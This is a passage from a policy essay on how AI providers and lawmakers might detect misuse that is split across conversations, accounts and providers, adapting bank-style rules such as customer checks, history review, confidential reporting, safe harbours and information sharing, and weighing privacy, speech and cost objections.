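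The missing mental state matters a great deal for split requests. The model that drafted the manager's letters participated in her export in the ordinary sense of the word. If such participation were enough for guilt, a provider could be guilty of a crime that nobody there had reason to notice. Requiring knowledge or recklessness would solve that problem but bring back the difficulty of proving what a large company knew.

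### What current rules require

None of the main AI safety laws requires a provider to add up a user's requests across conversations or accounts.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm a single incident could cause, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law adds up the damage from an incident but not the requests that led to it, and the harm from the illegal cameras would fall far below its threshold.

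New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A provider could comply with either law while screening each message separately, if its published plans were accurate and met the law's other requirements.

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks. The chapter suggests several measures, including monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. A company could choose history-based monitoring to meet its commitments, but the code doesn't specify whether to judge a message, a conversation or an account.

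According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major proposals in the US Congress in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The measures it describes mainly concern the testing and release of models. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might cover an agent that harmed someone by inventing a buyer, but it fits poorly when a user deliberately requested every step.

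### A bank-style package, part by part

Lawmakers who wanted to fill this gap could borrow five parts of the system that banks use.

**Customer checks.** Banks have to identify their customers. The same duty would make it harder for AI users to return under a new name after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or to spread work over many accounts. It would not stop the trading firm, which is a real company, and it would be excessive for someone who wants help with a recipe. Checks make the most sense for access to advanced biological or hacking capabilities, for resellers, and for people a provider has already banned over a serious threat. People would still get around some checks by using recruits and false identities, as they did with cold medicine.

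**History review** is the most important part, because only it can reveal the connection between the tender and the notice. The duty should cover a short list of serious harms and specify how long the provider must keep the relevant records. A person should read the original requests before the provider takes any lasting action against the user. The duty could pass to zero-retention customers themselves, with an independent reviewer for cases where a customer's own management is under suspicion.

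**Confidential reports.** A bank can report a customer confidentially and keep handling her deposits while investigators watch. An AI provider that kept helping with a dangerous project might add to the harm, but refusing or banning the user would reveal that it had noticed something. Secrecy is therefore less useful to an AI provider than to a bank. The provider could tell the user about the ban and let her appeal without revealing whether it had reported her to the authorities.

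Banks have 30 days to file a report, which would also be far too long for a threatened shooting. Providers should report immediate threats to the police and slower plans, such as an illegal export, to a specialist agency that can compare reports. No agency now receives reports on every kind of AI misuse, so Congress would have to create one or divide the work among existing agencies.

A provider that reports in good faith needs a safe harbour like the one that protects banks from lawsuits by the people they report. Protection from victims' lawsuits is harder to justify. Copyright law offers a possible model, because it protects internet providers that adopt a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor objected that the majority's narrow liability rule left those providers with little reason to seek that protection. A safe harbour works as an incentive only when a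 company would otherwise risk liability.

A reasonable compromise for AI would be to presume that a provider took proper care if it kept the required records, reviewed them and acted on what it found. A victim could rebut the presumption by showing that these steps existed only on paper. The law could also bar claimants from using the mere fact of a review as evidence of negligence. It should still let them use a provider's decision to ignore its reviewers, because that may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

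**Sharing between providers.** Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, and protects them from liability for doing so. AI companies already exchange some tips, but the Stored Communications Act may restrict sharing the content of conversations. A law like Section 314(b) could let AI companies share account details, technical traces and a short explanation of why they are suspicious.

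If the manager requested the letters from one provider and the notice from another, sharing tips would help, but only after one of the providers became suspicious. Sharing could also spread mistakes. If five companies ban a user because a sixth raised a false alarm, she loses access to nearly the whole market. Each company should therefore have to review its own records before acting on a tip, and should delete any tip that proves wrong.

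### Objections and replies

People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal problems that they would not discuss with a bank. Keeping those conversations creates a target for hackers and litigants, even if no employee reads them. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping only the exchanges that a classifier links to a listed harm. But an early request in a split plan may look harmless, so the provider would delete some of the evidence it later needed. Privacy should take priority over a full history for most subjects, since an unnoticed ticket fraud does limited damage, but not for biological weapons.

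Providers would also probably report too much, as banks do, if they could be penalised only for missing a case. In the worked example, a duty to report that began only after the second review would avoid about 99 per cent of the reports on innocent users. The agency could reduce the number further by telling providers which reports were useful and by penalising persistent failures of the system instead of single mistakes.

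The free speech objection is strongest where the only evidence is words. A crime novelist, a frightened spouse and a would-be poisoner may ask some of the same questions, and people who expect to be reported to the police may stop asking. The law could limit reports to cases with some sign of a real plan, such as an actual victim, a purchase or an attempt to get around a refusal the provider had explained. Providers would then miss some dangerous users who showed no such sign. Requiring providers to keep and review certain records for their own decisions would also be safer than making them search on behalf of the police, which courts might treat as a government search.

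A small company might not be able to afford specialist reviewers. Exempting companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties, would protect start-ups but could send dangerous users to them. Basing the duty on what the model can do would be better. A small business that builds on a large provider's model could rely on that provider's monitoring, and small developers could buy a shared monitoring service.

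Finally, anyone can download some capable models and run them on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests. Strict rules for hosted models would push some careful criminals towards these. But many misusers are not careful, and the threat reports describe people who stayed with hosted services even after bans. The best hosted models also tend to be more capable, so people who switched would usually get a weaker model. Companies that rent out computers for running downloadable models could check some customers, but they often can't see the prompts. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine, so investigators there would have to rely on evidence from outside the model, such as the freight company's records of where the cameras went.
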